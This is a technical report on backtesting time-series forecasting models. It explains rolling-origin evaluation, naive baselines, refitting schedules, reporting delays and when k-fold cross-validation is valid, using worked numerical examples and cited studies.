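# Backtesting Time-Series Forecasting Models: How to Choose Among Candidates, and How Backtests Mislead

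## What a backtest is and what it estimates

A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data. For each of a series of earlier dates, the tester makes the forecast that the method would have given with only the data available then, and scores it against what happened. Forecasters in business, economics and the natural sciences use backtests to choose between methods, mostly because it takes too long to wait and score forecasts of the future, though that is a better test.

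Stanford's *Backtesting and Time Series Validation*, a chapter of course notes, works through a typical choice between two models, here for forecasting tomorrow's Air Quality Index in Los Angeles. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the index daily for each county, and higher numbers mean dirtier air. One model is a linear regression on yesterday's index, the averages of the last three and seven days, and the day of the year. The other predicts that tomorrow's index will be the same as today's. The chapter fits the regression to data from 2021 and 2022, then uses both models to forecast each day of 2023 from the data up to the day before. The regression's average error is 16.4 index points, compared with 16.1 for repeating today's value. But the regression has the higher R² (the share of the variation in the actual values that the forecasts account for), at 0.686 against 0.662.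 R² depends on squared errors, which give large misses more weight, so the regression must have done better on the large misses and worse on the ordinary ones. A team that looked only at the regression's R² would have deployed it without learning that its average error was slightly larger than that of repeating today's value.

### Terms

A time series is a sequence of values in time order, y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the date being forecast. The symbol ŷₜ₊ₕ denotes the forecast from origin t at horizon h, and yₜ₊ₕ denotes the actual value. The Los Angeles test has 365 origins, from 31 December 2022 to 30 December 2023, and a horizon of one day.

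A candidate is a complete forecasting procedure, consisting of the type of model, its inputs, its settings and the rule for refitting it as new data arrive. A regression that is refitted every month and the same regression fitted only once are two different candidates, and they can score differently. Training data are the values used to estimate a candidate's parameters, and test data are the values used to score its forecasts.

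Autocorrelation and stationarity matter throughout the rest of this report. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. Air quality is highly autocorrelated, and yesterday's index has a weight of 0.76 in the Los Angeles regression. A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. In practice, this usually means a constant mean, a constant variance, and a covariance between values that depends only on how far apart they are. Strong stationarity is stricter and requires the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values to be the same wherever the run begins. The Los Angeles series meets neither definition, because its mean and variance change with the seasons and wildfire smoke causes sudden peaks.

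### Why a good fit is not enough

Fitting every candidate to all the data and keeping the one with the smallest residuals is a poor way to choose a model, for time series or any other data, though it takes less computation than a backtest. Residuals are the gaps between fitted and actual values. Adding an input to a least-squares regression, even a column of random numbers, cannot increase the sum of its squared residuals, because the fit could always set the new coefficient to zero. A curve with as many coefficients as there are data points passes through all of them. The extra coefficients fit accidents of the training period that will not recur, and the errors in estimating them affect every later forecast.

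Hansen and Timmermann (2015) note that someone who estimates several models is quite likely to find one that fits substantially better than a simple benchmark, even when the benchmark is the true model. Out of sample, on data not used for fitting, the simpler model has the advantage unless the larger one really is better. Forecasting comparisons from the 1980s supported this. *The Future of Forecasting* (Gardner and Makridakis, 1988) reported considerable evidence that quality of fit did not correlate closely with later accuracy. It also reported that accuracy one step ahead seemed to have little to do with accuracy at longer horizons, which is a reason to run a backtest at the horizon the user needs.

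An alternative to backtesting is Akaike's information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of how well the model fits the data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) states that, for time-series models, choosing the model with the lowest criterion is equivalent in large samples to choosing the one with the lowest squared error one step ahead on new data. The method needs no held-out data, so it suits short series. But it can compare only models whose likelihoods come from the same calculation on the same data, which rules out comparing exponential smoothing with ARIMA, the two standard statistical families. It is also poorly suited to machine-learning models, because their number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity.

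Diebold, who co-developed the best-known significance test for forecast errors, complains in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2012) that the literature has used the test to compare models when he meant it for comparing forecasts. He argues that methods that use the full sample are simpler and more compelling for comparing models. He has a point when the question is which model better describes the process, because a backtest then wastes data. But someone choosing a procedure to run next month, including its refitting rule, is comparing forecasts.

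### The naive forecast

The copying rule in the Los Angeles example is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value or, for seasonal data, the value from one season earlier. Every backtest should include it among the candidates, and for some series no other forecast can improve on it.

The clearest case is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise with a mean of zero: yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ₊₁. The value h steps after origin t is yₜ plus h further noise terms. If these terms are independent and each has variance σ², the naive forecast yₜ has an expected squared error of hσ². Suppose another method forecasts yₜ + c, where c is an adjustment computed from data available at the origin. Future noise is independent of c, so the expected squared error is hσ² + c², which is larger than the naive forecast's unless c is zero. The other method may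 still win a particular backtest, but only by luck, and it would lose its advantage in a long enough test. Hewamalage and colleagues list stock prices, wind power and wind speed as series that come close to random walks.

The naive forecast is hard to beat even where the theory does not apply. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, cites a comparison by Schnaars in which none of the five other extrapolation methods was more accurate than the naive forecast. The comparison used 98 annual series of consumer-product sales, with forecasts up to five years ahead.

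Plots are a bad substitute for the comparison. One-step naive forecasts look excellent when plotted over the actual values because they are the same line shifted one step to the right. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines rather than the vertical gap, which is the forecast error. Any model that mostly follows the last value will look just as good.

The method already in use is usually reasonable to include, and for a fair comparison, all candidates should have the same data. Armstrong describes a published comparison in which the researchers fitted their preferred model to 28 observations and the competing model to two.

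### Ranking, tuning and estimating

People use backtests for three purposes. The first is to rank candidate models and pick the best. The second is to tune a single candidate, for example by choosing how many past values to include in the regression or how long the training window should be. The third is to estimate the error to expect after deployment, which a planner needs to decide how much spare stock or generating capacity to hold.

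A backtest can estimate errors well but rank candidates poorly, or the reverse. Suppose the true later errors of four candidates are 10, 11, 12 and 13. A test that puts them at 10.8, 10.4, 12.7 and 12.3 is within 0.8 of each true error, but it misidentifies both the best and the worst candidate. A test that puts them at 15, 16, 17 and 18 ranks them correctly, but it is useless for planning because every estimate is 5 too high. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) begins with a similar example and then measures how well ten testing methods choose models. The study used 3,111 series, most of them daily series from a forecasting competition. Each method picked one of 50 models using the first 70 percent of a series, and the models' errors on the remaining 30 percent determined which would have been the best choice.

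The testing methods picked the best of the 50 models only 7 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a random draw. But the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28 to 0.58 percent higher than the best model's. The models were different settings of 11 algorithms, so many were likely to perform almost equally well, as is usual when tuning. On series with fewer than 1,000 observations, however, the gap rose to between 1.2 and 2.3 percent. Every testing method also sometimes chose a model with a much larger error than the best one.

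The methods that estimate error well are not always the ones that choose models well. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared estimated errors with actual later errors on 62 real series. Methods that trained on the past and tested on what followed tended to overestimate the error. Variants of k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others, tended to underestimate it. The ordinary shuffled form of k-fold cross-validation was among the worst estimators on the 31 non-stationary series. Yet in the later and larger study of model choice, the same shuffled procedure led to a performance loss of 0.32 percent, compared with 0.28 percent for the best method.

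A backtest can rank models correctly even when its error estimates are off, because ranking depends only on the differences between scores. When all the candidates face the same unusually hard month, or all train on less data than they will have in use, their errors rise together and their ranking can stay the same. But short training periods hurt a model with many parameters more than a simple one, so a backtest with early origins can favour a simple model that would lose once both had the full history. Using the same backtest to choose a model and to estimate its error creates another problem. The lowest of many scores is too low to serve as an estimate, because it was the lowest partly by luck.

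### The assumption underneath

All three jobs depend on the assumption that errors at past origins resemble the error at the next one. The user wants to know the expected error of a forecast from today's origin, whose outcome nobody has observed yet, but a backtest gives the average error at origins where the outcome is available.

A backtest can be a poor guide to future error even when nothing unusual happens, as the Los Angeles data show. The Stanford chapter also refits its regression at the start of each month of 2023 and scores it on that month alone. The average error was 9.3 points in January, 9.6 in February and 6.8 in March. A forecaster who tested on only those three months would have expected an error below 10, but the error in July was 27.6.

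A backtest relies on the forecast errors being stable, even if the series is not. A random walk is non-stationary because it wanders further from its starting point over time, but the naive forecast's one-step errors are just the noise terms, which behave the same way throughout. Ranking candidates also requires less stability than estimating their errors. If the smoke season doubles both candidates' errors, the backtest's estimates will be half the true errors, but the ranking will not change. Hewamalage and colleagues note that no way of dividing up past data can allow for a sudden break that lies wholly in the future.

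### Names and origins

The same test goes by several names. Economists call it a pseudo-out-of-sample test, because the test data played no part in the fitting but the tester already knows the outcomes. Researchers who work with continuously arriving data call it prequential evaluation, and use each observation first to test the model and then to train it. Meteorologists, oceanographers and hydrologists call it a hindcast, though that term also covers runs that use information a forecaster would not have had. For example, a wave hindcast may take measured winds as its input. This tests the wave model fairly but overstates forecast accuracy, since a real forecast would have to predict the winds as well. Backcasting is a different test that uses later data to "forecast" earlier values. Armstrong treats it as a fallback for when data on the causes exist only for recent years.

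In finance, a backtest usually means a test of a trading strategy. The tester uses forecasts to simulate trades at past prices and scores the result by profit. An accurate forecast may still earn nothing if the market price already reflects the same information. A strategy test must also assume how its own trades would have moved prices, which is unnecessary when forecasting something like air quality. From here on, this report discusses backtests scored by forecast error.

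Outside the markets, too, a forecast with a low error is not necessarily useful. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army issued 934 forecasts of whether there would be a tornado and got 917 right, including 11 of the 14 tornadoes that occurred. If he had forecast "no tornado" every time, he would have got 920 right but missed every tornado.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (Armstrong and Grohman, 1972) gives one of the first full descriptions of a backtest from successive origins. Using data up to 1962, Armstrong and Grohman forecast US domestic air travel for each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast the remaining years again, and repeated this until the data reached 1967, which gave 21 forecasts for each of three methods. The average error was 5.8 percent for their econometric model, 19.3 percent for an extrapolation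 of the last ten years' growth, and 28.1 percent for the published judgement of the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison was not quite even, because the agency made its forecasts at the time, while Armstrong and Grohman built their model after the events. They admit this in a footnote, but argue that they knew too little about air travel for hindsight to have made much difference.

The practice spread slowly. In 1988 Gardner and Makridakis still complained that most studies made all their forecasts from a single date. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) examined test design, which researchers had neglected in favor of the choice of series and error measures. For a single series, Tashman recommended moving the forecast origin forward, re-estimating the model's coefficients at each move, and using more than one test period. Few forecasting programs at the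 time could do all of this adequately.

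## How to run a rolling-origin backtest, and how it differs from a single split

The quickest way to test forecasting methods on past data is a single split. The tester fits each candidate to the early part of the series, forecasts the rest from one origin, and compares the errors. A rolling-origin backtest repeats this from successive origins, so it gives several forecasts at each horizon instead of one. It requires more computation and more decisions, most of which can be settled by matching how the forecaster will use the method in practice.

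### The procedure

1. Fix the decision and its horizon. A shop that orders stock every Monday for delivery two weeks later needs a forecast, each Monday, of sales in the third week from then. A test of next-day forecasts would tell it little.
2. Choose the first origin. It must leave enough earlier data to fit the most demanding candidate and enough later data to score the forecasts.
3. Fit every candidate using only data up to the origin.
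4. Forecast each horizon up to the longest one the decision needs.
5. Record each forecast in its own row, with the candidate, origin, horizon, target date and actual value. Anyone who keeps the forecasts as well as the errors can change the error measure later without running the models again.
6. Move the origin forward by a fixed step, which adds the newly observed values to the available data.
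7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the longest horizon would run past the end of the series. If a candidate's refitting rule does not call for a new fit at some origin, keep the old fit and give it the new data as inputs.
8. Average the errors for each horizon across origins. If the decision depends on several horizons, combine those averages with weights that suit the decision. Average by origin as well, to see whether one candidate's lead comes from a single stretch of the series.

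A rolling-origin backtest on n values, with a first origin at t₀, a longest horizon of H and a step of p between origins, has (n − H − t₀)/p + 1 origins, rounded down. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, a guide to software for these tests, gives an example with 25 values, a first origin at 15, a longest horizon of three and a step of one. That gives 25 − 3 − 15 + 1 = 8 origins, the last at 22.

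### A worked example

This example uses a series of twelve values: 100, 102, 101, 105, 107, 106, 110, 112, 111, 104, 109, 105. The two candidates are the naive forecast and the mean of the last four values. The user needs forecasts one, two and three steps ahead. Each candidate gives the same forecast at all three horizons.

A single split might put the origin at 9 and test on the last three values, which are 104, 109 and 105. The naive forecast is then 111, and the four-value average forecast is (106 + 110 + 112 + 111)/4 = 109.75. The naive forecast has absolute errors of 7, 2 and 6, with a mean of 5.00. The four-value average has absolute errors of 5.75, 0.75 and 4.75, with a mean of 3.75, which is 25% lower.

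Those three errors provide less evidence than they seem to. All three values fell below both forecasts, so the lower forecast was better by exactly 1.25 each time. The split shows only that the series dropped after period 9 and that the average happened to be the lower of the two forecasts.

In the rolling-origin backtest, the first origin is 4 because the average needs four values. The last origin is 9 because each origin must leave three values to score. These six origins give 18 errors for each candidate.

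| Origin | Next three values | Naive forecast | Absolute errors | Mean | Four-value average | Absolute errors | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 107, 106, 110 | 105 | 2, 1, 5 | 2.67 | 102.00 | 5.00, 4.00, 8.00 | 5.67 |
| 5 | 106, 110, 112 | 107 | 1, 3, 5 | 3.00 | 103.75 | 2.25, 6.25, 8.25 | 5.58 |
| 6 | 110, 112, 111 | 106 | 4, 6, 5 | 5.00 | 104.75 | 5.25, 7.25, 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 112, 111, 104 | 110 | 2, 1, 6 | 3.00 | 107.00 | 5.00, 4.00, 3.00 | 4.00 |
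| 8 | 111, 104, 109 | 112 | 1, 8, 3 | 4.00 | 108.75 | 2.25, 4.75, 0.25 | 2.42 |
| 9 | 104, 109, 105 | 111 | 7, 2, 6 | 5.00 | 109.75 | 5.75, 0.75, 4.75 | 3.75 |
| All | | | | 3.78 | | | 4.61 |

Over all six origins, the naive forecast has a mean absolute error of 3.78, against 4.61 for the four-value average. It is more accurate than the average at each of the first four origins and less accurate at the last two. The average is centred one and a half periods before the origin, so it lags behind the series while the series rises. After the peak of 112 in period 8, this lag helps because the average has not climbed as far as the latest value. Someone who believed that the rise had ended for good would give the last two origins more weight.

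The averages by horizon are also worth having:

| Horizon | Naive forecast | Four-value average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 5.08 |

One candidate is fairly clearly better at forecasting one step ahead. At three steps, the candidates' errors total 30 and 30.5, so changing one error by half a point would produce a tie. The 18 errors also come from only eight actual values, so they aren't 18 separate pieces of evidence. For example, the drop to 104 in period 10 counts three times, once at each horizon.

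When data are scarce, the tester can continue past origin 9, forecasting fewer steps ahead as the data run out. Svetunkov also shows this variant. Here it adds one-step and two-step forecasts from origin 10 and a one-step forecast from origin 11, for 21 errors per candidate. The naive forecast still has the lower overall mean, 3.71 against 4.36. But that mean now includes eight one-step errors and only six three-step errors, which gives more weight to the short horizon, so the averages by horizon are safer to compare.

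### The case against a single origin

Tashman wanted a test to produce enough forecasts at each horizon, and errors that do not depend on one phase of the business cycle. A single split of a single series does neither, because it gives only one forecast per horizon and all of them come from the same period. For example, a retailer that tests only on December learns which method best forecasts Christmas sales, but that method may not be the best for the rest of the year.

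A longer test period does not fix this. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that, with one origin, the only way to get more errors is to forecast further ahead, which mixes very different tasks. The last few values may largely determine a good forecast one step ahead but hardly matter 400 steps ahead, where trend and seasonality dominate. The method with the lowest average error over all 400 horizons may be poor at the one horizon the user needs.

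Svetunkov notes that an outlier or a sudden change of level just after the origin can also make a poor model score best. Using more origins reduces the outlier's effect but does not eliminate it.

Recent results on air pollution suggest that a ranking can depend heavily on which dates are scored. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, tested forecasts of daily PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 425 European monitoring stations. They forecast one to seven days ahead from the start of each month over two years. In a version with nine candidate models, they shifted the monthly calendar so that almost none of the scored dates stayed the same, and the winning model changed at 85.9 percent of stations. When they moved only the refitting dates and kept the scored dates the same,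 it changed at 22.8 percent. Many of the nine models were close in accuracy, so a change of winner often made little difference to accuracy. However, each of these tests had about two dozen origins, and a ranking from a single split, which has only one, may depend even more on the dates chosen.

The same result is a reason to score every candidate from the same origins. If one model fails to produce a forecast for some date, the tester should either drop that date for all candidates or substitute a fallback forecast, and should report how often this happened. Otherwise, a model that skips hard dates gains an advantage.

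A single split can be enough when there are many series that end at different times. In the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, for example, entrants forecast thousands of such series. One origin per series then covers many different phases and seasons, so averaging across series captures varied conditions, as averaging across successive origins does for one series. Thousands of series that all end in the same month don't provide this variety, because they share the same December or the same recession.

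Contests also use one origin because moving it forward would give entrants some of the test values, which organisers keep hidden so that nobody can fit to them. Computing time justifies a single origin only when producing the forecasts is itself very slow. If a model takes a week to train, the tester can train it once on data up to the first origin and then forecast from many later origins by feeding it the new observations, which requires only one fit, the same as a single split.

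### The first origin, the step and the number of origins

An early first origin gives more errors to average, but the first few come from models trained on little data. A seasonal model needs at least two full cycles, and preferably more, because a pattern seen in only one cycle could be chance. In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) gave monthly models 36 observations, or three seasonal cycles. All candidates share the same first origin, so it must be late enough for the one that needs the most history, which was the four-value average in the worked example.

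If the series is seasonal, the test should cover at least one whole year, or it may miss a period that is hard to forecast, such as the Los Angeles summer. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) used a full year for this reason, forecasting daily sales up to 28 days ahead and weekly sales up to 13 weeks ahead.

Zanotti also moved the origin one period at a time, which gives the largest number of errors, but neighbouring test periods overlap heavily, so each adds little new information. With a step equal to the longest horizon, each actual value appears in only one test period, but there are fewer origins, and the result may depend on where they start. In the twelve-value example, a step of three starting at origin 4 uses origins 4 and 7, and the naive forecast has the lower error, 2.83 against 4.83. Starting at origin 6 uses origins 6 and 9, and the candidates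 tie at 5.00. If computation allows, a step of one avoids having to choose between these two sets of origins.

Matching the step to the real forecasting cycle is also sensible. If planners forecast only on Mondays, a backtest with Monday origins evaluates the kind of forecasts they will make. If they forecast every day, a seven-day step is a mistake because every one-day-ahead forecast in the test would be for the same day of the week. A twelve-month step in a monthly series has the same fault, since every one-month-ahead forecast would be for the same calendar month.

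The number of origins needed depends on how far apart the candidates are and how noisy the errors are, but eight, as in Svetunkov's diagrams, is few. A test on simulated data in his guide happens to show this. The series consists of independent random values with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the model gives the same forecast at every horizon, so its expected error is the same one, two and three steps ahead. Across eight origins, the measured errors were 10.3, 10.8 and 12.5 percent of the series mean. The increase is due to chance, but a reader might conclude that the model gets worse at longer horizons. All three errors are also too high, since forecasting 100 every time has an expected error of about 8 percent.

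### Expanding or fixed-length windows

As each new origin adds data to the training set, an expanding window keeps all the earlier values, while a fixed-length window drops the oldest ones. The choice makes no difference in the worked example because neither candidate uses more than the last four values.

The expanding window trains on all the data before each origin, which helps when the series is short, and Zanotti chose it because most forecasters work that way. But old data may describe a process that no longer exists. For example, including a shop's sales from before a competitor opened next door can make its forecasts less accurate. The training set also grows from one origin to the next, so a fall in error over time might reflect a longer history rather than easier conditions.

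A fixed-length window keeps the amount of training data equal and drops old observations, but estimates are noisier when the window is short, and the tester has to choose its length. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the choice of window makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which already give distant values very little weight. It can matter a good deal for a machine-learning model that weights all training examples equally, regardless of age. For short series, they also describe a compromise in which the window expands until it reaches a chosen length and then stays at that length.

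Expanding and fixed-length windows require the same number of fits, but with an expanding window each fit takes longer than the last because it uses more data. In a test that starts with two years of data and runs for one, the final fits use almost 50 percent more data than the first. A tester who is unsure which window is better can enter the same model with each window as separate candidates, though this doubles the number of fits.

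### Refitting, and when it pays

When new data arrive, a forecaster can do one of three things. The option that takes the least work is to leave the fitted model unchanged and give it the new values as inputs, which Tashman calls updating. The forecaster can also re-estimate the coefficients, which he calls recalibration. The option that takes the most work is to reconsider the form of the model as well, for example whether it should have a trend or a seasonal component.

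Statistical software usually recalibrates exponential smoothing and ARIMA models at every origin, since they are quick to fit. Forecasters who use machine learning more often update the inputs and retrain only now and then. The difference in cost is large. The Los Angeles test had 365 daily origins, and the number of fits would depend on the refitting rule as follows:

| Refitting rule | Fits per candidate | Fits for 20 candidates |
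|---|---|---|
| At every origin | 365 | 7,300 |
| Every 7 days | 53 | 1,060 |
| At the start of each month | 12 | 240 |
| Once, at the first origin | 1 | 20 |

Methods that fit a separate model for each horizon multiply these figures by the number of horizons, and methods that fit each series separately multiply them again by the number of series. Trying ten settings at each refit raises them another tenfold. Katz's study covered 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition with 36 origins each, or about 1.7 million forecast origins. Reconsidering up to twelve forms of exponential smoothing at each origin takes as many as 20 million fits.

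Katz re-estimated the coefficients every month but varied how often the model's form was chosen. Choosing the form less often saved most of the computing time and lost little accuracy. For forecasts up to three months ahead, choosing it every eighth month instead of every month raised the average error by 0.06 percent and took 16.7 percent of the computing time. Choosing it only once raised the error by 0.87 percent and took 6 percent of the time. On a subset of longer series, choosing it only once raised the error by 1.3 to 1.9 percent, and this increase did not clearly grow as the horizon lengthened to 18 months.

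Katz's models got new coefficients every month, but Zanotti's retail study examined what happens when a forecaster leaves the coefficients alone too. It tested ten global models, which learn one set of parameters from all the series together, on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Compared with retraining every week, going a year without retraining raised point-forecast error by less than 5 percent for every model except CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. On the weekly data, retraining less often sometimes improved accuracy. Moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75 percent.

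Forecasts of a range or a probability needed more frequent retraining. On the daily data, their accuracy fell steadily as the gap between retrainings grew, though by no more than 5 or 6 percent. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) repeated the test with averages of several models. When the models were never retrained, the error of the averaged point forecasts rose by less than 2 percent on the daily data and less than 3 percent on the weekly data.

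Global models may be a favourable case for infrequent retraining. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that they tolerate it better than models fitted to one series at a time, because they use patterns that many series share. Zanotti also attributes the small losses to stable demand in both retail datasets.

Full refitting at every origin can be the best choice when the process changes. In Katz's simulations, it did best when the series had an abrupt and lasting shift. When the disturbance was an outlier or a short burst, rules that seldom changed the model did better, because reacting to a temporary event made later forecasts worse. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining only when a detector signalled a change, using real processor and memory loads from several computers. Retraining with the detector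 gave lower errors on half of the series. But on one machine, scheduled retraining was much more accurate for both processor and memory, apparently because that machine needed retraining more often than the detector triggered it.

Refitting once to save time is risky if the deployed model will be refitted monthly, even on a stable series, because the refitting schedule can change which candidate wins. In their air-pollution study, Monahan and da Silva mainly compared the naive forecast, a seasonal ARIMA model and XGBoost, another tree-based method. They scored the same dates twice, once with models fitted a single time and once with models refitted every month. The winning model differed on at least four of the seven horizons at 35.3 percent of the European stations and 31.5 percent of 365 stations in the United States.

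Training the single fit right up to the test period barely changed the result. The original fit left out the last quarter of the history before the test, so at a typical European station its training data ended 637 days before the test began. That gap could have explained part of the result, but closing it only reduced the average difference between the two versions' rankings from 0.80 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for complete reversal.

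These findings are compatible with the small accuracy losses in the retail and M4 studies. When candidates are nearly equal, a change of 1 or 2 percent in one model's error can reorder them. At most of the European stations, Monahan and da Silva found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the models, and rankings changed more at those stations than at the others. Choosing the wrong model there sacrifices little accuracy. But a tester who wants the right ranking should use the same refitting schedule as the forecaster, since forecasting is harder for a model that goes a year without refitting than for one refitted every month.

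The exact refitting date can also affect which model wins. Moving it by fifteen days, with the same target dates, changed the winner at 4.9 percent of the European stations and 6.3 percent of the American ones. Running the backtest again with a shifted schedule is an easy way to check for this. If the winner changes, the candidates are too close for the backtest to separate, and the forecaster can choose the simpler one or the one that takes less computation to run.

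A tester who hasn't chosen a refitting schedule can compare several in the same backtest. One of them can be a rule that refits the model when errors grow, as long as the tester runs the rule inside the backtest and includes the refits triggered by false alarms. In Katz's study, the rules that reacted to the slightest sign of a better model produced errors up to 3.4 percent higher than those from choosing the model's form every month.

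### Reporting delays

Forecasters rarely have data up to the moment they forecast. Sales figures may arrive the next morning, and official statistics weeks after the period they describe. The backtest should include the same delay. If data arrive d periods late, a forecast made in period t has its origin at t − d, so a target h periods after t is h + d steps from the origin.

In the worked example, suppose the user wants next period's value but each figure arrives one period late. The relevant errors are then those at horizon 2 (3.50 for the naive forecast and 4.50 for the average), rather than those at horizon 1 (2.83 and 4.25). If each figure arrives two periods late, the relevant errors are those at horizon 3, where the naive forecast's lead almost disappears. Ignoring the delay would make both forecasts look more accurate than they will be and exaggerate the difference between them.

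Short delays are easy to overlook. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts tomorrow from a summary of all of today, so it cannot run until midnight. Users who work from nine to five see the forecast the next morning, when it is a forecast for the same day. Inputs can also have different delays. A model of electricity demand might have this morning's temperature but only last week's meter readings, so the tester has to cut off each input at its own date.

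Delays also affect scoring when the publisher revises its figures. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) recommends rebuilding the information available at each origin, freezing the forecasts, and scoring them only once the chosen release of the actual value is out. For example, the tester might score every forecast against the figure published 90 days after the period ends. The most recent periods do not have that figure yet, so the tester should leave them out rather than use the latest available number.

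These gaps are meant to reproduce real conditions. Gaps meant to reduce the dependence between training and test data follow a different rule for length.

### The model that goes into use

A rolling-origin backtest evaluates the fitting procedure, so it leaves no single tested model to deploy. For example, refitting a regression every month for a year produces twelve regressions, each with its own coefficients, and the backtest averages their errors.

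After the backtest, the forecaster runs the winning procedure once more, with the latest available date as the origin. With an expanding window, the final model trains on all the data, including the earlier test periods. With a fixed-length window, it trains on the most recent stretch. Keeping the last model from the backtest would ignore the newest observations. Keeping the model with the lowest error would be worse, since its test month may simply have been easy to forecast.

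Nobody has tested this final model, which makes some forecasters uneasy about using it. But if they held back recent data to test it, the model would again be out of date by the time it had a score. Comparing its coefficients with those of the last few refits is a reasonable safeguard, because a sudden jump may reveal a data error or a change in the series. In the worked example, the naive forecast won over the six origins, and it has no coefficients to estimate. Its forecast for periods 13, 14 and 15 is the last observed value, 105, whereas the four-value average would have given 107.25.

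## When ordinary cross-validation can be used on a time series

A rolling-origin backtest leaves much of a series untested. In the twelve-value example, it scored no forecasts for the first four periods, and its earliest forecasts used only four observations. K-fold cross-validation, the usual way to test models in machine learning, tests on every part of the data and trains each model on most of it. To do so, it drops the rule that training data must come before test data. This does little harm for some models and series but makes the results worthless for others.

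### Cross-validation on a table of lagged values

Forecasters who use machine learning usually turn a series into a table. Each row has p consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. With p = 2, the twelve values give ten rows. The first row has inputs 100 and 102 and target 101, and the second has inputs 102 and 101 and target 105. A regression or tree model then treats each row as a separate example.

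Ordinary k-fold cross-validation shuffles these rows and splits them into k equal parts, or folds, usually five or ten. Each fold serves as the test data for a model trained on the others. With five folds, each model trains on eight of the ten rows and is tested on the other two, so every row is tested once.

The usual justification for this method assumes that the rows are independent and come from the same distribution. Neighbouring rows in a lagged table are not independent. The value 105 in period 4 is the target of one row and an input in the next two, so when that row is used for testing, its target is probably also an input in the training data. Most test rows also come before some of the training rows. A forecaster in period 6 could not have trained a model on periods 7 to 12, and if the series changed in period 9, the cross-validated model has the advantage of training on data from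 after the change.

In a random walk, no forecast of the next value can have an expected squared error below σ², the variance of the daily noise εₜ. Shuffled cross-validation can report half that for a flexible model that takes the date as an input, because the model can estimate a missing day by averaging the day before and the day after. The error of that estimate is (εₜ − εₜ₊₁)/2, which has a variance of σ²/2. A model that uses only lagged values can't interpolate like this, because none of its inputs comes from after the target date.

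### What the variants remove

Several variants of cross-validation are meant to reduce the dependence between training and test rows. Blocked cross-validation uses k unbroken stretches of the series as folds instead of shuffling the rows, so only the rows at the edges of a test block have close neighbours in the training data. The hv-blocked version also deletes training rows on each side of the test block. A gap of p rows is enough to ensure no training row shares a value with a test row.

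Modified cross-validation, also called non-dependent cross-validation, keeps the shuffling but deletes every training row that is close to any test row. This can leave very little training data. The next table shows one fold of each method for the twelve-value series, with two lags and a gap of two. It identifies each row by the period of its target.

| Method | Test rows | Training rows |
|---|---|---|
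| Shuffled k-fold | 5, 10 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12 |
| Modified | 5, 10 | none |
| Blocked | 7, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| hv-blocked | 7, 8 | 3, 4, 11, 12 |

The problem persists in longer series. With 200 rows, ten folds and five lags, shuffled cross-validation trains each model on 180 rows. The modified version trains each model on only about 60 rows on average, while the hv-blocked version uses at least 170.

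Purged cross-validation comes from finance, where a target often covers several periods. If each row's target is the total return over the next 20 days, the targets of neighbouring rows have 19 days in common. Purging deletes the training rows whose target periods overlap those of the test block. An embargo deletes some further rows after the block, to let any remaining dependence fade. (Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, despite its name, is a way to measure the effects of choosing among many candidates.)

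These deletions don't stop a model from training on the distant future, and they don't prevent leakage from preprocessing, such as scaling the whole series before splitting it.

### Why it can work for autoregressions

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, argue that ordinary cross-validation with shuffled data is acceptable under two conditions. The model must be purely autoregressive, meaning its only inputs are earlier values of the series, and its errors must be uncorrelated. The model can be anything from a linear regression to a neural network.

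The reasoning starts by splitting each value into two parts, yₜ = μₜ + εₜ. Here μₜ is the best possible forecast from past values and εₜ is noise that nobody could have predicted. Let mₜ be the forecast from a model trained on the other rows. Its squared error is

(yₜ − mₜ)² = εₜ² + (μₜ − mₜ)² + 2εₜ(μₜ − mₜ).

The first term averages σ² for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. The second term is the squared distance between the model's forecast and the best possible one, which is what the tester wants to compare. Cross-validation therefore ranks the candidates correctly, on average, if the third term averages zero. That requires the forecast mₜ to be uncorrelated with the noise εₜ.

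The forecast for a test row depends on the row's inputs and the model's coefficients. The inputs all predate the row's error, εₜ, so they cause no problem. The coefficients are estimated from other rows, and if the model has enough lags, the errors in those rows are uncorrelated with εₜ. But if the model lacks a lag it needs, neighbouring errors are correlated. Fitting the rows around the test row then partly fits the test row's error too, which a real forecaster could not do.

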